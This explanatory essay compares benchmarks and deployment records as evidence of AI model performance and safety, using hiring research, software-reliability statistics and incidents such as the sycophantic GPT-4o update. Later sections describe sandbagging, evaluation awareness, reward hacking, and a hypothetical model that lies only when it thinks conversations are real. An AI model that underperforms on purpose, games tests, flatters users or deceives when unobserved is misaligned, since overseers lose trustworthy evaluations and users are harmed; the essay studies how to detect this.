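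More recent evidence for the tests is no stronger. Ryan, Harvey and colleagues found no relationship between Combine results and playing time among players in the same position who entered the league in 2024. Only about 3% of college players are invited to the Combine, though, and slow runners rarely are, so range restriction must explain some of this result.

College records can also be poor predictors. *Predicting the National Football League* (2021) cites a study in which Wolfson, Addona and Schmicker concluded that college statistics have little value for predicting how quarterbacks will perform. It also cites one in which Pitts and Evans found that quarterbacks' scores on a cognitive test correlated positively with performance. A quarterback's college statistics depend heavily on his teammates and opponents, so even a detailed record can reveal little about the individual.

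An AI model's months in service and number of users measure its experience. They show how much opportunity there was to observe failures, but a forecaster also needs to know how many failures occurred.

### School grades and the SAT

Universities probably have the best data on whether a test improves predictions based on past performance, because almost every applicant has school grades and many also take an admission test. The main American test is the SAT, which covers reading, writing and mathematics.

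The College Board, which owns the SAT, cites a 2019 national study in support of the test. In that study, school grades correlated .53 with first-year university grades, the SAT correlated .51, and the two together correlated .61. School grades alone therefore explain 28% of the variation in first-year grades, and the SAT adds 9 percentage points. These figures include a correction for range restriction.

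Critics often cite a study of about 78,000 University of California students by Saul Geiser and Roger Studley. Without such a correction, school grades alone explained 15.4% of the variation in first-year grades, and adding the SAT raised this to 20.8%. But applicants also had to take subject tests on material they had learned at school. Grades and subject tests together explained 22.2%, and adding the SAT raised this only to 22.3%.

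The two sides disagree less about the SAT's validity than their conclusions suggest. Both sets of figures show that adding the SAT to grades usefully improves prediction. In California that gain almost disappeared because the university already had another test that supplied the same information.

At the most selective American universities, the SAT seems to predict first-year grades better than school grades do. Friedman, Sacerdote and Tine reported in 2024 that students with the top score of 1600 had first-year averages 0.43 grade points higher than students of similar background who had scored 1200. The difference between students with a perfect school average of 4.0 and those with 3.2 was less than 0.1. Nearly all the students at these universities had excellent school grades, so the grades could no longer distinguish them. A deployment record has the same weakness if all the models being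 compared have passed almost every check in their records.

Most tests for predicting success in education have been signs, according to *Predicting Performance in Higher Education Using Proximal Predictors*. Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro (2018), in *Admission testing for higher education*, studied a sample-based test instead. Applicants for a psychology degree at a Dutch university studied two chapters of a first-year textbook, then took an exam on them. In the 2013 intake, exam scores correlated .49 with average first-year grades.

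The university had more places than applicants willing to enrol, so it turned nobody away, although applicants did not know this when they took the exam. Range restriction was therefore much less of a problem than usual, and arose only because some low scorers chose not to enrol and some students dropped out. Over three intakes, the exam predicted about as well as school grades in most comparisons, and it improved on predictions from grades alone. In a separate group of psychology students, exam scores were unrelated to cognitive ability, so the exam does not seem to have been just another intelligence test.

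### How far the comparison with hiring holds

Hiring research assumes that the person who earned the record is the one who will do the job. This holds for a model that stays in service unchanged, perhaps better than it does for people, who learn, tire and lose interest. It does not hold for a new model, which has only its predecessor's record. The football result is a further reason for caution, because a player's own record lost validity within four years. Hiring research therefore supports relying on a model's own record, but only data on AI models can show how far a predecessor's record can stand in for it.

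The pooled hiring estimates come from tens of thousands of people, while an AI evaluator may have a dozen comparable models. If a test correlates .33 with performance among 60 employees, the usual 95% interval runs from .08 to .54. With 12 models, it runs from −.30 to .76. Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes the models are independent. Several may come from the same developer and share training data and methods, so they tend to succeed and fail together. Psychologists needed decades of pooled data to learn that much of the variation between their small studies was chance, and AI models may change too quickly for anyone to accumulate comparable data.

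Preparation also affects hiring tests and benchmarks differently. Sackett and colleagues consider it an advantage of work samples and knowledge tests that applicants can improve their results through study. Someone who practises welding for a welding test becomes a better welder. A model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers may score higher without becoming more useful. The benchmark's validity for earlier models would then be a poor guide to its validity for that one. Employers have the same problem when a test leaks, but they can usually write a new one before the next round of applicants.

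A person also fills one post, while a single model can do millions of jobs at once. A firm that hires a hundred people using a moderately valid test will make many mistakes, but the good and bad surprises will partly cancel out. A firm that adopts one model repeats a single choice everywhere, so a hidden weakness affects every customer whose request triggers it. The estimated gain from a better test still holds on average over many such choices, but one firm makes few of them.

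On the other hand, a track record becomes more reliable as it grows. Sackett and colleagues give the example of supermarket cashiers, whose speed in one week correlated .80 with their speed in another, while their average speed over four weeks had a reliability of .95. A widely used model can produce that much evidence on a common outcome within hours, which leaves less noise for a benchmark to compensate for. But a larger record doesn't help with harms too rare to appear in it.

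Given these differences, the validity of .33 for work samples is no reason to expect the same of a benchmark. That figure comes from studies of people, most of them already in the job, whose performance was usually rated by their supervisors. The arithmetic for overlapping predictors still applies to models, because it doesn't depend on who or what the candidates are. The distinction between length of service and quality of work also applies.

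The advantage of samples over signs is less certain. It was modest in hiring, and work samples have sometimes failed completely. Evaluators also need to check samples against real use. Smith repeats a warning from Robertson and Kandola, who found a median correlation of .75 when one simulation of decision-making at work was used to predict performance in another. They thought such figures could reflect a test's reliability more than its ability to predict performance on the job. The same could be true of a high correlation between two AI benchmarks. Still, samples have an advantage that matters more for AI than it did in hiring, because developers are likely to train their models towards whatever evaluators measure. Training on realistic, varied samples of the work should at least make a model better at that work.

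## What a track record can and cannot establish

A large number of users is weak evidence that a model performs well, just as long experience is weak evidence that a job candidate will. In April 2025, OpenAI explained a fault that had just reached the public, in a post reproduced by Longterm Wiki, and said in the same post that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

### What turns use into evidence

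Besides counts of use and outcomes, a forecaster needs to know how likely people were to notice each outcome and whether future use will resemble past use. A mistake about any of these can greatly change the forecast. Suppose a developer has received 40 reports of a model recommending a dangerous drug dose, out of 10 million conversations. If users report half of such errors, the true rate is 8 per million conversations. If they report one in a thousand, it is 4,000 per million. If only 200,000 of the conversations were about medicines, the error rate among those conversations, which is the rate a hospital needs, is fifty times higher in either case.

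Even long-established systems for counting harm miss many cases. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* gives 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers, and an estimated 382 when unreported crashes are included. The corresponding figures for injuries are 77 and 103. A chatbot's errors are probably harder to count than crashes, because a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain about it.

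Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a good record for one part of a self-driving car, a monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. The log has an entry for every decision, with the software version, the sensor data and the driving conditions. Someone then has to establish what the right decision was. If the monitor allowed the movement, later events usually show whether it was right to do so. If the monitor braked and nobody was hurt, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to determine whether the braking was necessary. A chatbot's safety filter presents the same problem, because nobody sees what a user would have done with a blocked answer.

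In Salako and Muhammad's worked example, the log contains 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record four failures without distinguishing the two types, so anywhere from none to all four could be missed dangers. They find that coarse records can support dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### The rule of three

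A developer may have no recorded case of a serious harm at all. If the monitoring works, a clean record still limits how common the harm can be. Let p be the chance of the harm in any one conversation, and assume that conversations are independent of each other. The chance that n conversations in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so long a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

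(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three in statistics, a harm that never appears in 300 conversations could still occur as often as once in 100. If it never appears in a million conversations, it could still occur as often as 3 times in a million.

A developer therefore needs about thirty million conversations without the harm to rule out one that occurs once in ten million conversations. Ten million are not enough, because a harm with that rate has a 37% chance of not occurring in any of them. If the harm occurs once during the trial, the requirement rises to about 47 million. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could meet the thirty-million standard and still cause nearly ten such harms every day.

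Someone also has to check all thirty million conversations. If the monitoring system catches only a share d of the cases, the bound becomes 3/(d·n), so a system that catches a fifth of them needs 150 million conversations to reach the same bound. If reviewers read a random one million of the thirty million and find nothing, they rule out only rates above 3 in a million. The 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI analysed for its work on deployment simulation could at best rule out harms more common than about one in 430,000.

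Reading thirty million conversations at a minute each would take 250 people a full year. An automated classifier is far cheaper, but the developer then has to know d. Developers usually estimate d by running the classifier on known cases and counting how many it catches. A harm that has never happened has no known cases, so the developer has to invent some, and real ones may look different.

Common faults are much easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 occurrences. A fault that appears in 1 of every 10,000 conversations would occur about 96 times in 960,000 conversations, which a popular product might handle in an hour.

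### Results from aircraft software

Engineers who assess safety-critical software worked out the limits of what a failure-free record can show in the 1990s. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures in an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this demand is reasonable, because even at that rate 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure.

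Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also considered whether engineers could fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years.

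Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the point of view of somebody who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, that person should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It has a 95% chance of lasting another 53 hours. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours, or more than 114,000 years, without failing.

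An assessor who wants to claim more than this needs other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that is required to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but that engineers can test for only a thousand. Even a test with no failures adds so little evidence that the assessor must practically believe beforehand that the system meets the requirement. The same holds for an AI model when the harm is very rare compared with the amount of checked use. Most of the confidence then has to come from something other than the record, such as a capability test or an argument about the safeguards.

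Faults also become harder to find as a product improves, because the frequent ones appear first and engineers remove them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. After months of monitoring and repair, a model's remaining faults are likely to be the ones for which its record provides the least evidence.

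The waiting times do not apply directly to chatbots. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, and it has to handle almost all of them correctly for an hour of flight to be safe. Butler and Finelli showed that a system needing only one decision a month could meet the same standard after 16 days of accelerated testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They warned that judging whether an answer is correct usually takes much longer than producing it. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back on the pair's earlier work, similarly argues that doubts about the test set-up and the method of marking answers had become more important because cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. An AI developer can easily generate thirty million conversations but would find it hard to mark them reliably.

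They also complain that other researchers wrongly say they set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which no claim is credible. How much an assessor can claim depends on the system and on how much evidence is feasible to collect.

### What driverless fleets have accumulated

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

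The 400-year figure has attracted ridicule. On an engineers' mailing list, Derek Jones asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass use before it begins, and a fleet of 100,000 cars is already mass use. Both points are correct because they address different questions. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that this uncertainty is too great to justify deployment with high confidence.

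Companies have deployed driverless cars anyway and now have substantial records. Waymo's taxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have been. That works out to about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. With 185 crashes, the margin of error on Waymo's own rate is about 14% either way, so chance cannot explain so large a difference.

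Deaths are too rare for 270 million miles to show whether a car is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than a human driver. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over that distance. Even if nobody had died, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human average. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse, which is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but this means predicting one outcome from another. The company says its fleet has been driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would take about 42 years to reach 8.8 billion miles, although a growing fleet would get there sooner.

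Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticised the mileage data because the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The cars and their software also change, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that calculations with a constant accident rate suit only an unchanging vehicle in unchanging conditions. Waymo has been cautious about both kinds of change. When it introduced a new Hyundai model in July 2026, it put a specialist in each car, and in four new cities it planned to carry employees before members of the public.

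### Whose record it is

Strigini compares the problem to certifying an airliner. The authorities know that most types of large airliner have been safe, but they need to know whether a new type will be too, or whether it will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

Records of similar products help less with software than with machinery. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers can build a mechanical part to withstand more stress than it will meet in use. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, often with no identifiable stress, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Even a good run of earlier products is only modest evidence. For someone who starts with no opinion, n successes in n attempts make the chance of another success (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a developer whose last eight releases all went well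 would have a 90% chance of success with the ninth.

**A new version under the same name.** By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under that name. A customer who had used "GPT-4o" throughout had experience of several models. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied what an old system's record can support in such a case. If the old system fails on a share p of requests, and an assessor's confidence that the new one is no worse is c, the expected failure rate of the new one could be as high as

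1 − (1 − p)·c

With an old failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence that the new system is no worse, the bound is about 5 in 100. This is extremely pessimistic, because it allows for a worse system that fails every time, which a short trial would expose. But nearly all of the bound comes from doubt about the change, so it would still be about 5 in 100 if the old system had failed only once in a million requests.

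Littlewood and colleagues also found that an assessor can be too optimistic even when the new system is certain to be better, because the improvement can make a remaining fault harder to detect. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be faultless or to fail once in ten requests, and the new version, if faulty, would fail only once in a hundred. The new version then passes 100 tests. An assessor who applied the old system's failure rate would conclude that the new version is almost certainly faultless, since a system that fails once in ten requests has only a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing every test. But a system that fails once in a hundred has a 37% chance of passing, so there is still a 27% chance that the new version is faulty.

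When a developer releases a new version of a model, it keeps the same users and monitoring system, and it has a list of known faults to look for. The previous version's rates are a reasonable first guess for those faults, but not for new ones. Misbehaviour rates also change between versions, so the forecaster may need to give the old record less weight.

**The same model with new tools.** A model that has only held conversations has had no opportunity to delete a file. If the developer then gives it access to users' computers, the rule of three can't bound how often it will delete files, because the record contains no trials. Evidence about the model's knowledge and writing carries over better, because the model still uses both.

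Changes to the software around a model can also worsen its results, even when the model itself stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that its work had deteriorated. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company found three separate product changes, which affected different users at different times. One was meant to clear the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) explains that a bug made it do so at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Customers who used the same model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so the model's track record for those weeks depended on how people accessed it.

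**The same model with new users.** Littlewood and Strigini regard reliability as a property of a product in a particular environment. An operating system, for example, can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A model's environment includes what its users ask, and OpenAI noticed that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice in 2025 than a year earlier.

Suppose a model commits some fault in 2 of every 100,000 conversations about programming and in 50 of every 100,000 about personal problems. If 2% of conversations are personal, the overall rate is about 3 in 100,000. If the share rises to 20%, the rate becomes 11.6, nearly four times as high, even though the model hasn't changed. A developer can calculate the new rate in advance by reweighting the old ones, but only if its log records the type of each conversation. Reweighting also fails if new users do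 something that earlier users hardly ever did, such as deliberately trying to get around the safeguards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update had passed its benchmarks and a live comparison test with users. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

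The live comparison then used thumbs ratings as one of its measures, so a flattering answer that pleased the user counted as a success in both training and the test. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely without making the update look any worse. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), adds that the company had focused on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Some of the answers were dangerous as well as irritating. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

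The previous version's record would not have predicted the fault either, since OpenAI considered that version more balanced and went back to it. Only the expert testers gave any warning, and it was vague. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches based on such impressions, even when the figures look good. That may well be wise, but one correct warning is weak evidence that testers' unease predicts problems. OpenAI would also need to count the updates that made testers uneasy but turned out to be fine.

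Mass use exposed the model's sycophancy within days of the launch. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night to reduce the damage, then spent about 24 hours restoring the old version. Its account includes no figure for how often the model was sycophantic, so there is no rate to compare with the next version's.

After the incident, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. A test like this applies part of the old model's record to a new model that has no record yet. It will tend to overlap with the record it came from, and it is mainly useful for checking whether the next version has the same fault.

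### Anthropic's degraded service in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse or inconsistent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this looked at first like normal variation. The cause was three bugs in the systems that run the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

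One bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August, according to Anthropic's status notice, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). InfoQ reports that the routing error affected 16% of requests to that model in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified all the causes, and its *Model output quality* (2025) marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

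Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the problem. The company explained this partly by saying that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", as Willison quotes it in *Anthropic*. A test that marks only the final answer gives full credit to a model that makes a mistake and corrects it, even though a user still experiences the mistake.

Sampling noise may also explain some of the failure. Suppose a model normally scores 87% on a test with 448 questions, the length of GPQA, and a bug halves its accuracy on 1% of requests. The expected score falls to 86.6%, but chance alone moves a score on a test this short by about 1.6 points. If the bug affected 16% of requests, the score would fall to 80%, a noticeable drop, but only if somebody ran the test during the hours when the bug was at its worst. A benchmark result from before the release could not have helped, because the bugs were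 in the service and not in the model.

Users sent enough requests to run into even an uncommon fault, and they cared about the quality of the whole answer. But their complaints did not show how often faults occurred, and Anthropic could not easily work out the rate from them because its privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. These rules protect users, but they also kept engineers from examining many of the exchanges they needed to find the bugs.

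## What a model can do and what it usually does

In August 2025, Claude could still reach correct answers in Anthropic's evaluations while customers complained of worse service. Psychologists who study hiring have long studied a similar gap between what people can do and what they do day to day. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, trace the idea to Lee Cronbach, who divided hiring tests into two kinds. Tests of maximum performance, such as ability tests, measure how well candidates do at their best. Tests of typical performance investigate, in Cronbach's words, "not what the person can do but what he does".

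In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied the distinction to job performance. *Working Hard and Working Smart*, by Klehe and Anderson, lists three conditions for maximum performance: people know they are being evaluated, they accept an instruction to make their full effort, and the period is short enough for them to stay focused. Typical performance appears when people are largely unaware of any evaluation, nobody has told them to do their best, and the employer averages their work over a long period. Most real situations fall somewhere in between.

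The conditions are based on the idea that performance depends on both ability and motivation. When everyone is trying hard, differences in people's performance mostly reflect ability. Over an ordinary month, they also reflect differences in motivation.

### The supermarket cashiers and later studies

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared the typical and maximum performance of supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the average number of items a cashier scanned and the number of entries the cashier cancelled per shift. They measured maximum performance by speed and accuracy in several timed sessions. Cascio and Aguinis (2001) report in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* that the two sets of measures correlated "only slightly".

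Beus and Whitman pooled the later research in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance* (2012) and estimated the correlation at .42, which means that maximum performance accounts for about 18% of the variation in typical performance. Ability was more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance, as the theory predicts. The true correlation may well be higher, because many of the studies measured the two kinds of performance differently. Sackett complained in 2007 that field studies generally failed to measure both in the same way, at the same level of detail and at the same time.

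Klehe and Anderson's laboratory experiment comes closer to a fair comparison. They asked 138 students to look up computer prices on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came back, watched each student openly for five minutes and left. The software recorded what the students did throughout.

| | Before | While watched | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the task (%) | 70 | 82 | 59 |
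| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Performance score | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Efficiency of search method | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

The students worked harder when watched, but their search method was no more efficient. Their scores while watched correlated .65 with their scores before and .49 with their scores after. The two sets of unwatched scores correlated .73 with each other, although they were further apart in time. Klehe and Anderson report reliabilities of .75, .69 and .67 for the three periods. Correcting for noise with these figures raises the watched scores' correlations to .90 and .72, and the correlation between the unwatched scores to just over 1. The two sets of unwatched scores therefore seem to measure the same thing, and the watched scores something partly different. These results may not carry over to real jobs, because the task was a dull one done in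 a laboratory, and eight volunteers left before the end.

Employers usually test applicants' maximum performance but want to predict their typical performance. Cascio and Aguinis suggest that this mismatch may partly explain why hiring methods rarely account for more than 25% of the variation in job performance. Klehe and Latham's study of 167 business students is consistent with that explanation. Classmates rated the students' teamwork over the term and during one five-day period of high effort. Tests of relevant knowledge and skill predicted both ratings, while interviews about past decisions and future intentions, used to measure motivation, helped predict only the rating for the whole term. In an earlier analysis of students from the same programme, Klehe and Latham had also found that two types of structured interview improved the prediction of typical teamwork even after accounting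 for maximum teamwork.

### Capability tests and under-elicitation

A capability evaluation tests an AI model's maximum performance. The evaluators tell the model to solve the problem and often give it tools, a carefully written prompt and several attempts. A track record shows typical performance, since most users write a quick request and take the first answer. Tests of behavioural tendencies try to measure typical performance under test conditions, which is harder because the first of the three conditions for maximum performance is that people know they are being evaluated.

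The comparison with people is inexact. A cashier decides how hard to work, while a model's effort depends heavily on the developer or customer, who chooses how long it may reason, which tools it has and how many times it can try. A test's brevity matters for people because they tire. For a model, the more important difference between a short test and a long record is that the record averages over many users and kinds of request.

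A model that usually fails at a task can still be very likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem in 5% of attempts. A customer who asks once will usually see it fail. An evaluator who lets it try 50 times, and uses a program to recognise a correct solution, has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of seeing at least one success.

Whether 92% is the model's maximum depends on who is using it. Sackett describes maximum performance as what someone can produce on demand. If a basketball player normally makes seven out of ten free throws, even when concentrating, one lucky streak does not make ten the player's maximum. A programmer can run 50 candidate solutions and keep the one that works, so the model and the programmer together can produce a solution on demand. Someone following laboratory instructions might need weeks to find out which of 50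 versions was right, so for that person 5% is closer to the model's maximum.

A model may score low on a capability test because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators failed to bring it out, which is called under-elicitation. They may have written a poor prompt, left out a necessary tool or stopped too early. Training may have taught the model to refuse the request. A model could also recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which would break Sackett's second condition, that the person accepts the instruction to try hard.

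A repeatable success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Evaluators can strengthen that evidence by checking whether better tools or more attempts still raise the score. If better tools raise it from 20% to 35%, and ten times as many attempts then raise it only to 36%, evaluators have some reason to think the model is near its limit. If each improvement still adds 15 points, they don't know where the limit is. Even a score that levels off doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance, because a model that was holding back could produce the same result.

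Real use can also reveal abilities that the tests missed. Millions of users try things that no evaluator has thought of, and one success that others can repeat is enough to correct a low estimate. Some hiring researchers have similarly measured maximum performance by taking an employee's best result from ordinary work. Klehe and Latham list this method among the weaknesses of earlier studies. The best of many results is usually due partly to luck, so a developer that finds an impressive answer in its logs should check that the model can repeat it.

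### When a weak correlation is the right answer

A test and a record can rank models differently even if neither has any measurement error. Suppose a model's everyday performance is the sum of its capability and its habits, such as whether it checks its work and how it handles a vague request. Suppose also that the test measures capability and the record measures everyday performance, both without error, and that capability and habits are uncorrelated across models. If capability and habits vary equally, the test and the record correlate at 1/√2, or .71. If the standard deviation of habits is twice that of capability, they correlate at 1/√5, or .45, which is close to the pooled figure for people.

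In this example, the correlation is .45 even though the benchmark is well made and the monitoring is reliable. A developer might wrongly suspect either one, and changing the benchmark until it agreed with the record would make it a worse measure of capability.

How much the test adds to a forecast then depends on how people will use the model. If next year's use resembles last year's, the record already reflects both capability and habits, and the test adds nothing. If customers instead start giving the model better tools, checking its answers automatically and making it retry until it succeeds, habits would matter much less and performance would move towards the maximum. In the extreme case, where only capability matters, the record would explain 20% of the variation in the new results and adding the test would explain the other 80%. Someone trying to misuse a model also has good reason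 to push it towards its maximum, so a record of ordinary use may be a poor guide to what that person could achieve.

### How often a model recognises a test

A model's recognising a capability test doesn't distort the result as long as the model tries to do well. Such recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, is a problem for tests of behavioural tendencies. A model may behave better when it detects a test, and the evaluator will then underestimate how often it misbehaves in use. It may also behave worse, because a model that believes nothing real is at stake might treat a scenario as a puzzle and do things it would avoid with a real user.

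Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 as part of OpenAI's June 2026 study of whether replayed conversations can forecast misbehaviour. They compared real ChatGPT conversations, replays in which GPT-5.2 wrote a new answer to a past user's message, and six groups of conventional tests. Two groups tested alignment, one for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and one for reward hacking, in which it exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The other four tested capability in programming, mathematics and question answering.

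The researchers used three measures. In the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the whole exchange and decided whether it came from real use or an evaluation. In the other two, automated monitors read the reasoning the model wrote before answering. One looked for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test. The other looked for any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade its work, which the researchers call metagaming.

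| Source of the conversations | Labelled as a test (%) | Reasoning about oversight (%) | Reasoning that it is in an alignment test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| Replayed use | 5.12 | 0.076 | 0.007 |
| Scheming tests | 99.99 | 61.87 | 26.80 |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.00 | 76.03 | 1.20 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00 | 29.06 | 0 |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51 | 16.91 | 0 |
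| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 1.46 | 0 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89 | 0.84 | 0 |

The detector labelled nearly every conventional test run as an evaluation, but also about one in nineteen real conversations. Judging by its reasoning, it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real conversations seem to have involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork, which looks like a test.

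The labels measure GPT-5.2's maximum performance, meaning what it can recognise when asked to look. They don't show how often it notices a test while working on something else. The reasoning figures are closer to its typical behaviour, and they are much lower. In the mathematics test, for instance, the detector recognised 99.93% of the runs, but the model reasoned about oversight in only 1.46%. The reasoning figures could be too low, because the monitors can't detect a suspicion that the model doesn't write down. The true rate of unprompted recognition probably lies between the two figures, which are very far apart for many of these tests.

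Even the lower figures are a serious problem for the alignment tests. GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 62% of the scheming runs and 76% of the reward-hacking runs, more than 500 times as often as in real use. Williams and colleagues also report that this reasoning seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in replayed conversations. That finding is based on a judgement about what the model wrote rather than an experiment. Stronger evidence would come from giving a model the same task with and without the telltale features and comparing how often it misbehaves.

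Replayed conversations were much closer to real ones on all three measures. Evaluators can therefore avoid most of the problem by starting from real requests, and OpenAI says that many of its conventional evaluations already do. But these results cover only GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, and a newer model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

### Two imaginary models

Consider a model that could help someone make a dangerous poison but whose users have never asked it to. Its record contains 30 million conversations and no harm. By the rule of three, harm occurs in at most one conversation in ten million, and this is correct for its present users. The expected rate of harm is the product of three quantities:

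share of conversations with a harmful request × share of those requests the model agrees to × share of its answers that would work

Suppose the model would agree to 40% of harmful requests and half of its answers would work. If 1,000 people each asked once, about 200 would get working instructions. A test of behavioural tendencies could measure the 40%, and a capability evaluation could measure the 50%. The deployment record contains no information about either rate because nobody has made such a request.

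Someone who looked only at the tests would also make a mistake, because the tests would suggest that the model is dangerous when it has caused no harm so far. Tests can't show how many people will make such a request. Past use gives some indication, but it will be a poor guide if a new group of users arrives or word spreads that the model will help.

Suppose a model lies about its work in 100 of every 100,000 conversations it takes to be real and in none it takes to be tests, and that it recognises tests as well as the GPT-5.2 detector did. In 10,000 scheming tests, it would mistake about one for real use, so evaluators would almost certainly see no lies. It would lie in about 94.6 of every 100,000 conversations in real use and about 94.9 of every 100,000 replayed conversations. The model would therefore look honest in conventional tests, but evaluators could detect the lying by replaying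 conversations before release or from its deployment record afterwards, provided that their monitors could recognise a lie. Replay would work less well for a much rarer fault, because OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

A model may also suspect monitoring in deployment, since developers do monitor real conversations and a model could learn this from its training data. The GPT-5.2 detector doesn't rule this out, because it classified only whether a conversation was real, and a model can believe that a user is real and that someone else is reading along. The rate of reasoning about oversight is more relevant. It was 0.12% in real use, or about one conversation in 830, so GPT-5.2 seldom wrote down such suspicions, though it may have had others.

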